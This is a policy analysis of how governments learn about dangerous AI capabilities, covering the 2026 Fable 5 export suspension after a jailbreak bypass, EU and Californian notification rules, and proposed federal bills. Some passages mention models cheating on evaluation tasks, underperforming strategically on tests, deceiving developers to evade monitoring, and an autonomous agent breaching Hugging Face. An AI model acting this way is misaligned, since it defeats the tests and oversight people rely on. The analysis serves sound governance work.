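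| Controlled thing | Fit with the regulations | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Good, since the weights are the technology itself | Foreign staff at Anthropic, but not ordinary users |
| Dangerous answers | Arguable, if an answer is information necessary to develop or use a controlled item | Foreign users who receive such answers |
| Any use of the model | Doubtful, since export controls have not traditionally applied to remote use of software | Every foreign user |

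Lutnick's letter took the broadest approach. BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treat remote access to software as outside the rules if the user receives no technology or source code, and Mayer Brown found all three still on the BIS website. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it. The bill had not become law by November, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

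Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the best reply available to Commerce, which is that access may gradually transfer some of a model's capability through distillation. A rival laboratory can send the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused foreign companies of doing this.

The essay rejects the argument by comparing distillation with the reconstruction of source code. A skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, the form that a computer runs, yet giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. If the chance of a laborious reconstruction does not count as a release, it is hard to see why distillation should. The comparison works well for users in the United States but less well for users abroad, because sending them a program is an export even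 in object code. For users abroad, the better argument is that Anthropic never sends them the model.

Commerce could also have argued that individual answers are exports, since Anthropic sends them to users and an answer containing a working attack on a controlled system might qualify as technology. But Harvard Law Review points out that the letter named the models rather than any kind of answer, and did not identify the controlled items that the answers would help someone develop.

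The essay also suggests that Anthropic could have relied on an exception for widely disseminated software. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay's case, because Anthropic would be arguing both that its customers never received the model and that it had disseminated the model to hundreds of millions of them.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, challenged the order in a federal court in Washington on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the court with little to decide.

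BIS has since taken a more conventional route to control remote access to chips. Under the November 2026 rule that deleted 4E091, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China and certain other countries. This control at least applies to hardware that crosses a border, though WilmerHale doubts that existing law supports all of it. The rule also creates a new kind of "is informed" letter for such cases.

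### Precaution and its price

Anthropic's own statements support much of the case for the order. The company says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 is the same model behind filters. If the filters had failed badly, anyone with an account could have used those abilities against a hospital or a bank, and nobody could have undone the damage. A suspension is expensive but reversible, and this one ended after 18 days. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026), a commentary by an export lawyer, calls a fast, sweeping suspension the conservative choice, one that stops the export first and settles the technical merits later.

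Officials may also have worried that the bypass implied a larger risk: if Amazon's researchers could find one weakness, a foreign intelligence service with more time might find a worse one. This is probably a better argument than the claim by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". The concern about other weaknesses doesn't depend on the specific results in the Amazon report, so Anthropic's comparison with weaker models doesn't refute it.

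The same worry applies to every advanced model on the market. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and says that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would stop all new releases in the industry. At the time of the order, nobody had reported a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. A rule that covered narrow jailbreaks would have applied to Anthropic's competitors too, yet only Anthropic received a letter. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government did ask OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, but OpenAI had not yet released that model widely.

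The order also took the models away from people it was meant to protect, the defenders who use them to find flaws before attackers do. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions. The order had no published reasons, and Anthropic was already in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models, so it was bound to look like retaliation, whether or not it was.

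The public evidence on the bypass itself favours Anthropic. The government may hold classified evidence that would change this, but a court, a competitor or a customer cannot tell whether it does.

### Early access without a rule for using it

The government already had information about Fable 5 when the Commerce Department in effect withdrew the model three days after its release. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had an agreement with Anthropic to test models before release, and officials had examined Fable 5's safeguards.

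Under the encryption rules, a company with a sensitive product knows that it must submit a request and when it may start exporting, so it can plan even if it dislikes the rules. Anthropic, by contrast, had no list of test results that would stop a release, no date after which it could safely proceed, and no ruling to rely on if officials changed their minds.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, explained the order to Congress in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he referred to CAISI, which assesses models for the Commerce Department. He also said that BIS needs the State, Defense and Energy departments to sign off on licences but not on "is informed" letters, and that there had been no interagency review.

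Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong. Strong safeguards can still leave an unacceptable risk, so this does not contradict Kessler. The letter cited no test result, and the public record does not show whether officials required proof of serious harm, a credible demonstration or only a plausible worry.

The conditions for restoring access were just as undefined. The four House members asked what criteria Commerce would use and who would decide. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick said he had determined that appropriate safeguards were in place, but he did not name a test they had passed. Four days later he described the work with Anthropic as an effort to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. But a source had already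 told Reuters that the government approved the model before its release.

Anthropic accepts that governments have "no agreed-upon standard for when to act". It has begun drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score how far a jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack would need and how easily others could find the technique. The version Anthropic published on 30 June sets no score at which a developer must report a jailbreak to the government or the government may order a model withdrawn.

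Kessler told the same hearing that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process for early access that the president set out in June. The threat gives companies a reason to take part, but Anthropic had shared its model early and still received a letter. Under its new promises, Anthropic itself decides which jailbreaks are "significant" enough to report and which models advance the frontier "materially", much as an exporter decides which ECCN fits its product.

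## AI notification duties in force and proposed

Anthropic let government testers examine Fable 5 under an agreement, but some laws now require frontier developers to notify an authority about their models. Such laws are in force in the European Union and California. New York and Illinois have enacted laws that take effect later, and several bills are before Congress. Most of these measures require a report when a model passes a compute threshold, when a periodic deadline arrives or when something goes wrong. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a June 2026 bill, is unusual because it would require a developer to report a dangerous ability within days of discovering it. The FRONTIER Act, a July bill, would assign part of this work to licensed outside evaluators.

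| Question | EU AI Act, Article 52 | California SB 53, internal-use summaries | AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "High impact capabilities", presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | An assessment of catastrophic risk from the developer's own use of a model | A listed dangerous capability, among other things | An internal-use assessment, or an evaluator's finding that safeguards are no longer adequate |
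| Who owes it | The model's developer | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and revenue above $500 million | Developers that the Commerce Department designates | Large developers, and the evaluators of the very largest |
| Who classifies | The developer, then the Commission | The developer | Commerce designates models, and the developer judges what they can do | The developer and the evaluator |
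| Who receives it | European Commission | California's Office of Emergency Services | Secretary of Commerce | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| When | Within two weeks | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Within seven days | Every three months for developers, seven days for evaluators |
| Checks | Commission requests for information and tests of the model | No inspections, but penalties for false statements | Subpoenas and demands for records | Yearly audits and evaluator access |
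| What follows | Extra safety duties | Nothing automatic | Officials may respond to the risk | Corrective action, or an emergency order if the risk is imminent |

### Two weeks' notice in Europe

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a class meant for the most advanced models. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 51*, a model belongs to this class if it has high-impact capabilities, evaluated with suitable technical tools and benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations in total, a tenth of the Californian threshold.

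The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks of the model meeting the notification condition or the developer learning that it will. Developers often know before training starts that a model will meet the condition because, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains, training takes considerable planning and companies allocate the computing power in advance.

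Suppose a company decides on 1 March to spend 3 × 10²⁵ operations on a model that will take four months to train. It already knows the model will cross the threshold, so the notice is due by 15 March, before there is anything to test. If the company had planned to stay below the threshold but crossed it through later training, the two-week period would run from the day it crossed the threshold or first knew that it would.

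The notice must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. If the developer relies on the presumption, a calculation of training compute should be enough, so the Commission may learn nothing about the model's abilities in biology or hacking. Like the declaration of a chemical plant that makes harmless products, the notice shows the authority where to look.

In principle the duty also covers a model below 10²⁵ operations if it matches the most advanced models, because compute only creates a presumption. But the developer would have to conclude this about its own model, and it has little reason to try. The European Commission can therefore designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The Commission says the criteria include capability evaluations, the number of users and the model's access to tools.

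When a developer notifies the Commission that its model is above the threshold, it can also argue that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The argument must be based on the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). If the Commission finds the argument insufficiently substantiated, it must reject the argument, and the model remains classified as having systemic risk.

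Under this right of rebuttal, an AI developer that thinks its large model is harmless must send the Commission its reasons, so the Commission can see how the developer classified it. By contrast, an exporter that decides its VPN is not network infrastructure need not explain that decision to anyone. The burden of proof is on the AI developer, which also knows most about the model.

If the Commission itself has designated a model, the developer must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment and must give new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of models in the class while protecting trade secrets.

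### California's quarterly summaries

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) has been in force since 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. "Large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have most of the duties.

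Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Before or when they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results. The public and officials can read these documents, but developers may not publish them until they release the model.

A company may use its most capable model in its own research for months before selling it, and outsiders may not know that the model exists. SB 53 therefore requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services quarterly summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are confidential, though an earlier version of the bill would have required public disclosure, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

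The summary is due every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses and communicates to the office. The law sets no maximum interval and does not require the office to approve the schedule. It does not explicitly require developers to carry out assessments either. However, a developer's published framework must describe how it assesses internal use, and a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework. A company that wanted to stop assessing would probably have to rewrite the framework and publish its reasons.

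What the summary covers depends on the definition of catastrophic risk. The risk must be that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight
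- evade the control of its developer or user

A model that helps a criminal attack a power grid does not clearly fit either category, because the first leaves out cyber weapons and the second requires the model to act more or less alone.

### Which "critical safety incidents" are capability findings

SB 53 separately requires every frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law lists four kinds of incident:

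| Incident | Must harm have occurred? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to, alters or steals the model weights | Yes, death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Yes |
| The developer loses control of the model | Yes, death or bodily injury |
| The model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | No, but it must show materially increased catastrophic risk |

Only the deception category comes close to a capability finding. Engineers who notice that a model has been falsifying its activity logs to avoid monitoring may have to report it even though nobody has been hurt, because of what the behaviour shows about the model.

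Even this category requires the model to have done something. It also excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it, which is where a careful developer would hope to find the problem. The exclusion prevents a large number of reports about successful tests, but a developer whose test shows that its model is skilled at deception may have no incident to report. If the test was part of an assessment of internal use, the result might appear in the next quarterly summary.

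The harm requirements were deliberate. The legislative analysis lists an amendment that narrowed certain incident categories to those that result in harm. Yet according to the law's opening findings, incident reports help the government respond when dangerous capabilities emerge. If a thief copied the weights of a model that could help design a pathogen, the theft would not be a critical safety incident until somebody was injured.

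The penalty section, which sets fines of up to $1 million per violation, applies only to large developers. A smaller company with a frontier model must also report an incident within 15 days, but it faces no fine under that section if it fails to do so. The Office of Emergency Services must review the reports it receives from developers, though the law does not give it power to stop a release.

### New York, Illinois and the federal rule that lapsed

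New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state, compared with 15 days in California, but the duty to report still arises from an incident. Illinois has enacted a frontier AI law, SB 315, which also takes effect later.

The federal government once came closer to requiring regular reports of test results. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, used the Korean War-era Defense Production Act to make companies report on models trained above the compute thresholds described earlier. The companies had to disclose their training plans, how they protected the weights, and how the models performed in red-team tests, in which experts try to make a model do something harmful. Companies with very large computing clusters also had to report those clusters.

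In September 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule to make AI developers' reporting quarterly. A company would have notified BIS if it was training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or planned to do so within six months. BIS would then have sent the company questions about matters such as security and test results, and the answers would have shown what its models could do.

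President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before BIS finalized the rule. In June 2026 he signed another order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, as Mollenkamp reported for CQ Roll Call.

### A bill that makes capabilities reportable

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026. The bill, H.R. 9477, went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce (LegiScan, *Bill Texts*, 2026). His office states in *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* that the bill aims to have developers report "dangerous capabilities, security breaches, and safety incidents" to the Secretary of Commerce.

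The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) gives a developer seven days from when it "knows, or reasonably believes" that something reportable has occurred. Three of the reportable categories are mainly about capabilities:

- abilities that could materially help offensive cyber operations against important software or infrastructure
- evidence that a model, "when unprompted", can materially speed up or automate advanced AI research
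- abilities that could help people develop, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that would otherwise be beyond them

In each case the consequences must be potentially serious for national security or public safety. The other categories include attempts by a model to evade human control, theft of weights, and near misses that only luck prevented from becoming serious, such as when a user could have caused a disaster with the model but did not want to.

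The bill's wording suits incidents better than capabilities. A developer must report once reportable activity "has occurred", but a capability does not occur on a particular day, and a model may have had it for weeks before anyone ran the right test. The most sensible reading is that the seven days start when the developer has enough evidence to believe the model has the capability, which is how the select agent rules treat a hospital that identifies a dangerous bacterium.

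The words "when unprompted" are a bigger problem because engineers normally ask a model to do research. Read literally, they exclude a model that could run a laboratory's whole research programme on request. The drafters may have meant to exclude only results that testers obtained with unusual effort.

The bill also leaves Commerce to decide which models it covers. Commerce would have 180 days after enactment to set "capability or other thresholds" and designate models and developers. If officials had to designate each model individually, they might not know about an unreleased model until its developer reported it, and the developer would have no duty to report it before it was designated. Commerce could avoid this by designating every model above a general threshold.

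Failing to report could cost up to $2 million, with each day counting separately. In return, governments could not use a report to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty. They could still use the information to prevent a risk to national security or public safety. An order like the one Anthropic received would probably fall under this second exception, though a developer could argue that the order is a form of regulation.

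### Reports from outside evaluators

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with four other members. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the bill as the frontier-oversight core of a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) borrows much of its language from SB 53 and would close some of the gaps. Theft of model weights and loss of control would count as critical safety incidents even if nobody was hurt. The developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it had occurred. Catastrophic risk would include help with a cyber weapon that is not publicly available. The developer would also have to send the new under secretary quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, unless the under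 secretary agreed to a different schedule.

The difference in how an incident is defined could change what developers must report. In July 2026 an autonomous agent built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. If that counts as a loss of control, OpenAI would have had to report it under the FRONTIER Act. Under SB 53, the loss-of-control category would apply only if the breach had caused death or injury.

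Large developers would also have to register every year, giving their names, addresses, owners and contacts. The registration would not list their models or what those models can do, so officials could not use it as they use a select agent certificate.

Under the bill, capability information would reach the government fastest through independent verification organisations licensed by the under secretary. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire one. The organisation would have access to the company's staff, systems and unredacted records, and would report to the government at least every six months.

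If new information or "emergent model capabilities" convinced the evaluator between these reports that the developer's safeguards were no longer adequate, it would have seven days to tell the government and the developer. If it also concluded that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could order the developer to restrict the model or stop using it, but would have to give written reasons and state what would end the order. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic covered neither point in any detail.

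However, an evaluator would have to report inadequate safeguards, so a capability would trigger a report only if it made the safeguards inadequate. Under the bill, safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An evaluator might find that a model had become far better at designing weapons, decide that the company's controls were strong enough, and not have to file a seven-day report.

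Anthropic proposed a slower arrangement in its June 2026 policy framework. The framework would require large developers to publish a risk report at least every six months, covering biological weapons, cyber operations, loss of control and automated research. The reports would summarise what the models can do and include internal models that are substantially riskier than those on sale. Developers would also report critical safety incidents to the government within 15 days. The threshold is 10²⁵ operations, combined with a revenue or spending test, and Anthropic suggests that lawmakers may later need one based on capabilities. Anthropic would have to follow these rules, so it has an interest in keeping them workable, but they would also bind its competitors.

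In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, focused more on what happens after a report arrives. They proposed a government coordinator that would receive evidence of dual-use capabilities from developers and other finders, then pass important reports to whichever agencies or companies could prepare a defence. If a model learned to find a new class of software flaw, for instance, the people who maintain the software would hear about it before attackers had the same tool. The proposal allows both mandatory and voluntary reports.

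### Congress after the November election

None of these bills had become law by the start of December 2026. In mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections. From January, they will hold majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

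The FRONTIER Act's sponsors have since come to disagree about the bill. Trahan published an outline of a new version on 19 November that would let states keep stricter laws, whereas the original would stop them from adding their own obligations in areas such as incident reporting. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures about AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. He hopes to pass the summer's AI bill before the new Congress meets on 3 January, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Any bill not passed by then will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

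Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wants Congress to pass his AI Kill Switch Act, which would give companies 15 days to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security. The department could order a shutdown. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The Hugging Face breach began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

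Some Democratic proposals come closer to capability-based notification. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has published a framework under which developers would promptly report "dangerous cyber capabilities" along with other safety and security incidents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five AI companies to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detection, though no statute backs the request.

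A large majority may not be enough to pass any of this, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump can veto them. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* therefore predicts that state laws, including those of California, New York and Illinois, will continue to set the standard companies must meet.

### GPT-6 Astra in August and September 2026

OpenAI grades dangerous abilities under its own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. In the 2025 version, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

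On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached this level, Reuters reported. It also paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that the model had reached Critical, and two days later it began releasing Astra to selected customers.

Neither Article 52 nor SB 53 required OpenAI to report either conclusion to an authority within days. The table assumes that OpenAI reached each conclusion on the day it announced it, and that the lapsed rule and the two bills were fully in force and covered Astra.

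| Duty | What OpenAI or its evaluator would have had to report | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | That the model met the compute threshold | Within two weeks of OpenAI's learning that it would, probably well before August |
| SB 53, internal-use summary | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from using Astra internally | Within about three months, so by early November for an assessment finished on 7 August |
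| SB 53, publication at release | A summary of the risk assessments and results | By 3 September |
| SB 53, incident report | Nothing, on these facts | No date |
| RAISE Act and SB 315 | Nothing, because the duties had not started | No date |
| BIS rule proposed in 2024 | The training activity, then test results if BIS asked | After the third quarter ended on 30 September |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | A detailed description of the cyber capability | By 14 August, or by 8 September at the latest |
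| FRONTIER Act, developer | A summary of internal-use risk | The next quarterly summary |
| FRONTIER Act, evaluator | Safeguards that were no longer adequate | By 8 September if the evaluator decided this on 1 September, or by 4 September if the risk was imminent |

The Commission would have learned from the European notice that a very large model was coming, but not that it could break into well-defended systems. OpenAI has also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which calls for a fuller report on a model's risks before the model goes on the European market.

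In California, the contents of the summary would have depended on how OpenAI expected the harm to happen. A risk that Astra might attack computers on its own would count as catastrophic if the damage could be large enough, but a risk that an employee might misuse Astra to plan an attack might not.

Which of the two dates applies under the AI Incident Reporting Act depends on whether being unable to rule out a capability amounts to a reasonable belief that the model has it. OpenAI could have argued that on 7 August it was only being cautious. But the bill's test is much easier to meet than OpenAI's definition of Critical, because the bill covers capabilities that "could materially enable or accelerate" serious attacks. OpenAI's next level down, High, covers models that remove obstacles to large-scale cyber operations. If Astra had clearly reached that level in earlier tests, the report would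 have been due before August.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the evaluator could have reported nothing between its regular reports if it thought OpenAI's safeguards were good enough, even when Astra reached the highest level on the company's own scale.

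## Which triggers and classification methods would work for AI

OpenAI graded Astra based on its own judgement of what the model could do. Several of the older regimes rely on facts that are easier to establish.

| Duty | Trigger | Who classifies | When it is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select agent registration | Named item: a listed agent or toxin | Government writes the list, the laboratory checks its stock | Before possession |
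| Dual-use research policy, 2014 | Named item and expected outcome: 15 agents, seven effects | Researcher, then a university committee | As soon as the work involved the agent |
| NIH's condition on the EcoHealth grant | Observed result: more than tenfold growth | EcoHealth | Immediately |
| High-risk research policy, 2026 | Expected outcome, with any agent | Researcher, then the university | Before applying for funds |
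| The same policy, for a surprise | Observed result | Researcher | Within 24 hours |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Schedule 2 | Quantity: 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year | Company, against a published list | 60 days before the year starts and 90 days after it ends |
| US encryption controls | Technical parameter, such as key length | Exporter, or BIS for sensitive products | Before export, with an annual report for some products |

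Triggers based on named items or quantities are easy to check against stock or records. A trigger based on an expected outcome requires a forecast, and one based on an observed result requires someone to run the right test and interpret it.

### A list of named models

A list works for plague because the bacterium changes little from year to year, but AI companies replace their best models every few months. METR (2026), a US non-profit that tests AI models, published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, and six weeks later OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached a higher level of cyber capability. The OPCW's members took 27 months after the Salisbury attack to add Novichok to Schedule 1. At that speed, an authority would list AI models after their developers had replaced them.

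It is also hard to define what counts as a separate model. A developer can retrain a model slightly, connect it to new tools or run many copies together without changing its name. Different names can also refer to the same underlying model, as with Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

A list of abilities would stay useful longer than a list of pathogens. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that evaluators test what a model enables a user to do, whichever pathogen is involved. They take their categories from the dual-use research policies and ask how AI could contribute to each. They still think pathogen lists are useful for controlling access to whole organisms.

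Naming a particular model is useful once officials have made a decision about it, as in Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, but they must already know about the model.

### Training compute and tonnes of chemical

Training compute is the closest thing in AI to a tonnage threshold, because a developer can work it out in advance. For the most common kind of language model, a standard approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

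where C is the number of operations, N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A model with 500 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens needs about 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold and below the Californian one.

A compute threshold resembles the tonnage rule for plants that make no scheduled chemicals but have what the UK government (2016) calls "versatile production capabilities". A large general-purpose model is versatile in much the same way, and we can't tell from its size whether anyone could use it to do harm.

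The comparison with chemical quantity limits fails over time, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same compute, while a tonne of a weapons ingredient will make about as much of the weapon in 2029 as in 2026. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for some dangerous ability halves every year. If the ability takes 10²⁶ operations in 2026, it will take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in 2029, and a model with that ability could fall below a 10²⁶ threshold. Computing also gets cheaper, so more ordinary models cross the threshold, and a fixed limit can end up covering too many harmless models while missing dangerous ones.

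Small models can also be surprisingly capable. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of o1-mini, which OpenAI released in September 2024 alongside a larger model, o1. OpenAI had trained both to work through a problem before answering. o1-mini beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, although it almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A few months later, its successor, o3-mini, matched o1 in both subjects.

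Models of this type perform better when they have more computing power for each answer. A training threshold doesn't count that power, so a user could make a model more capable without changing the number that determines its legal status.

Which compute should count toward the threshold is also open to argument. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether to include the compute that produces artificial training data, or training runs that failed and had to restart. When lawmakers first proposed compute thresholds, the standard view was that about 99% of a model's compute went into its initial training. By mid-2025, industry observers thought that later training used 10–20%. If a developer spends 9 × 10²⁵ operations on initial training and later training makes up 20% of the total, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, and the model exceeds the threshold only in states that also count later training. If models start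 to learn continuously from use, the total will keep rising after release.

These are strong objections to treating compute as a measure of danger, but they matter less if compute is used only to determine who must file a short declaration. The chemical tonnage rule is crude too, but inspectors can still use it to find most of the industry. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves expect the most powerful models of the next few years to exceed today's thresholds, and they know of no other model property that would work better as a proxy.

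### Benchmark scores as technical limits

Export controls often depend on a property that anyone with a copy of the product can measure, such as the speed of a VPN. For AI, the closest equivalent is a score on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems). A law could require notice from any developer whose model solves, say, 60% of a named set of hacking problems.

A limit based on a fixed benchmark would soon be as outdated as the 56-bit limit for encryption. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100%, which shows that the test was too easy to measure the model's full capability. OpenAI also worried that the test material may have been in the training data, so it built a private version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Legislators would have had to amend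 any statute that named the original benchmark.

Scores also depend on elicitation, meaning the instructions, tools, time and number of attempts that testers give a model. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim without its elicitation method applies only to one test configuration. It cites METR's 2024 finding that, on some tasks, changing the elicitation made much more difference than changing the model version. OpenAI's published cyber results for Astra come from a setting for approved defenders, and the default version might have scored differently.

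Other technical facts are more stable. A developer knows whether it trained a model on genetic sequences and whether it plans to publish the weights. A rule can use such facts to adjust its compute threshold, as Biden's order did for biological models.

### Expected outcomes

Under the 2026 research policy, a project needs review if experts would see a "non-trivial likelihood" of a dangerous outcome. A similar test for AI would be based on the danger itself, and a developer could apply it to a planned model before training began.

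However, the answer would almost always be yes for a leading company's next flagship model. OpenAI has treated models as High in cybersecurity since February 2026, and it builds each new flagship to be more capable than the last. Officials would receive much the same forecast from every leading developer and learn little about which model had acquired which ability.

The question would be more useful for narrow models. If a laboratory trains a model to predict which variants of a virus will evade immunity, an expert can see the possible danger from the project plan, even if the laboratory uses very little compute. But people would still disagree about borderline projects, as microbiologists already do about the 2026 policy. AI reviewers also have a much shorter record of past cases to guide them.

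### How far to trust a test result

With an observed result, nobody has to forecast anything. The difficulty is that competent testers can get very different results from the same model.

METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated on tasks, and its estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts.

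| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

If a law required notice at 50 hours, the model would fall below the limit by the standard method and above it by the other two. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. Even for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model that METR estimated at 162 minutes, the range was nearly fivefold, from 75 to 350 minutes.

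*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) calls a developer's evaluation a lower bound on what a model can do. Users may later find better methods than the testers used, and models sometimes underperform strategically on tests. Safeguards can also lower scores. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, an essay from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, notes that some newer models score below older ones in the same family because they refuse risky biology tasks.

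But a score can also be too high if the test data are contaminated or a cheat is counted as a success. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cites the International AI Safety Report 2026 on narrow tests, contaminated data and differences between testing and real use. It points out that these problems can overstate a model's practical performance but do not prove that a dangerous ability is hidden.

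A demonstrated feat sets a lower bound on a model's ability more reliably than a score does. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser, combined them into a working attack and ran commands on the underlying computer. If that account is accurate, Astra had the ability under those conditions, whatever later tests find. A failed attempt proves much less, because a more skilful tester might have succeeded. A law should therefore require notice after one verified success, but require several kinds of evidence before a developer can claim that a model lacks an ability.

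This works better for cybersecurity than for biology. A model can carry out an attack on a test computer from start to finish, but a biological weapon also requires materials, equipment and laboratory work, and nobody should test a model by trying to build one with its help. SecureBio expects biological danger to appear as a spectrum of "uplift", the extra help a model gives a user, with no single clear line. It recommends standard tests with a fixed configuration so that results from different models can be compared. That would remove much of the disagreement about scores, but officials would still have to decide how much uplift is too much.

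### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid much of this by applying the law to companies. Their sample text defines a "covered frontier developer" as one that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimated in 2025 that five to ten US firms were producing frontier systems.

They argue against making the law's coverage depend on dangerous capabilities. Experts disagree about which capabilities matter and how to measure them, and dangerous ones may emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. A company could also stay outside the law by not looking for dangerous capabilities.

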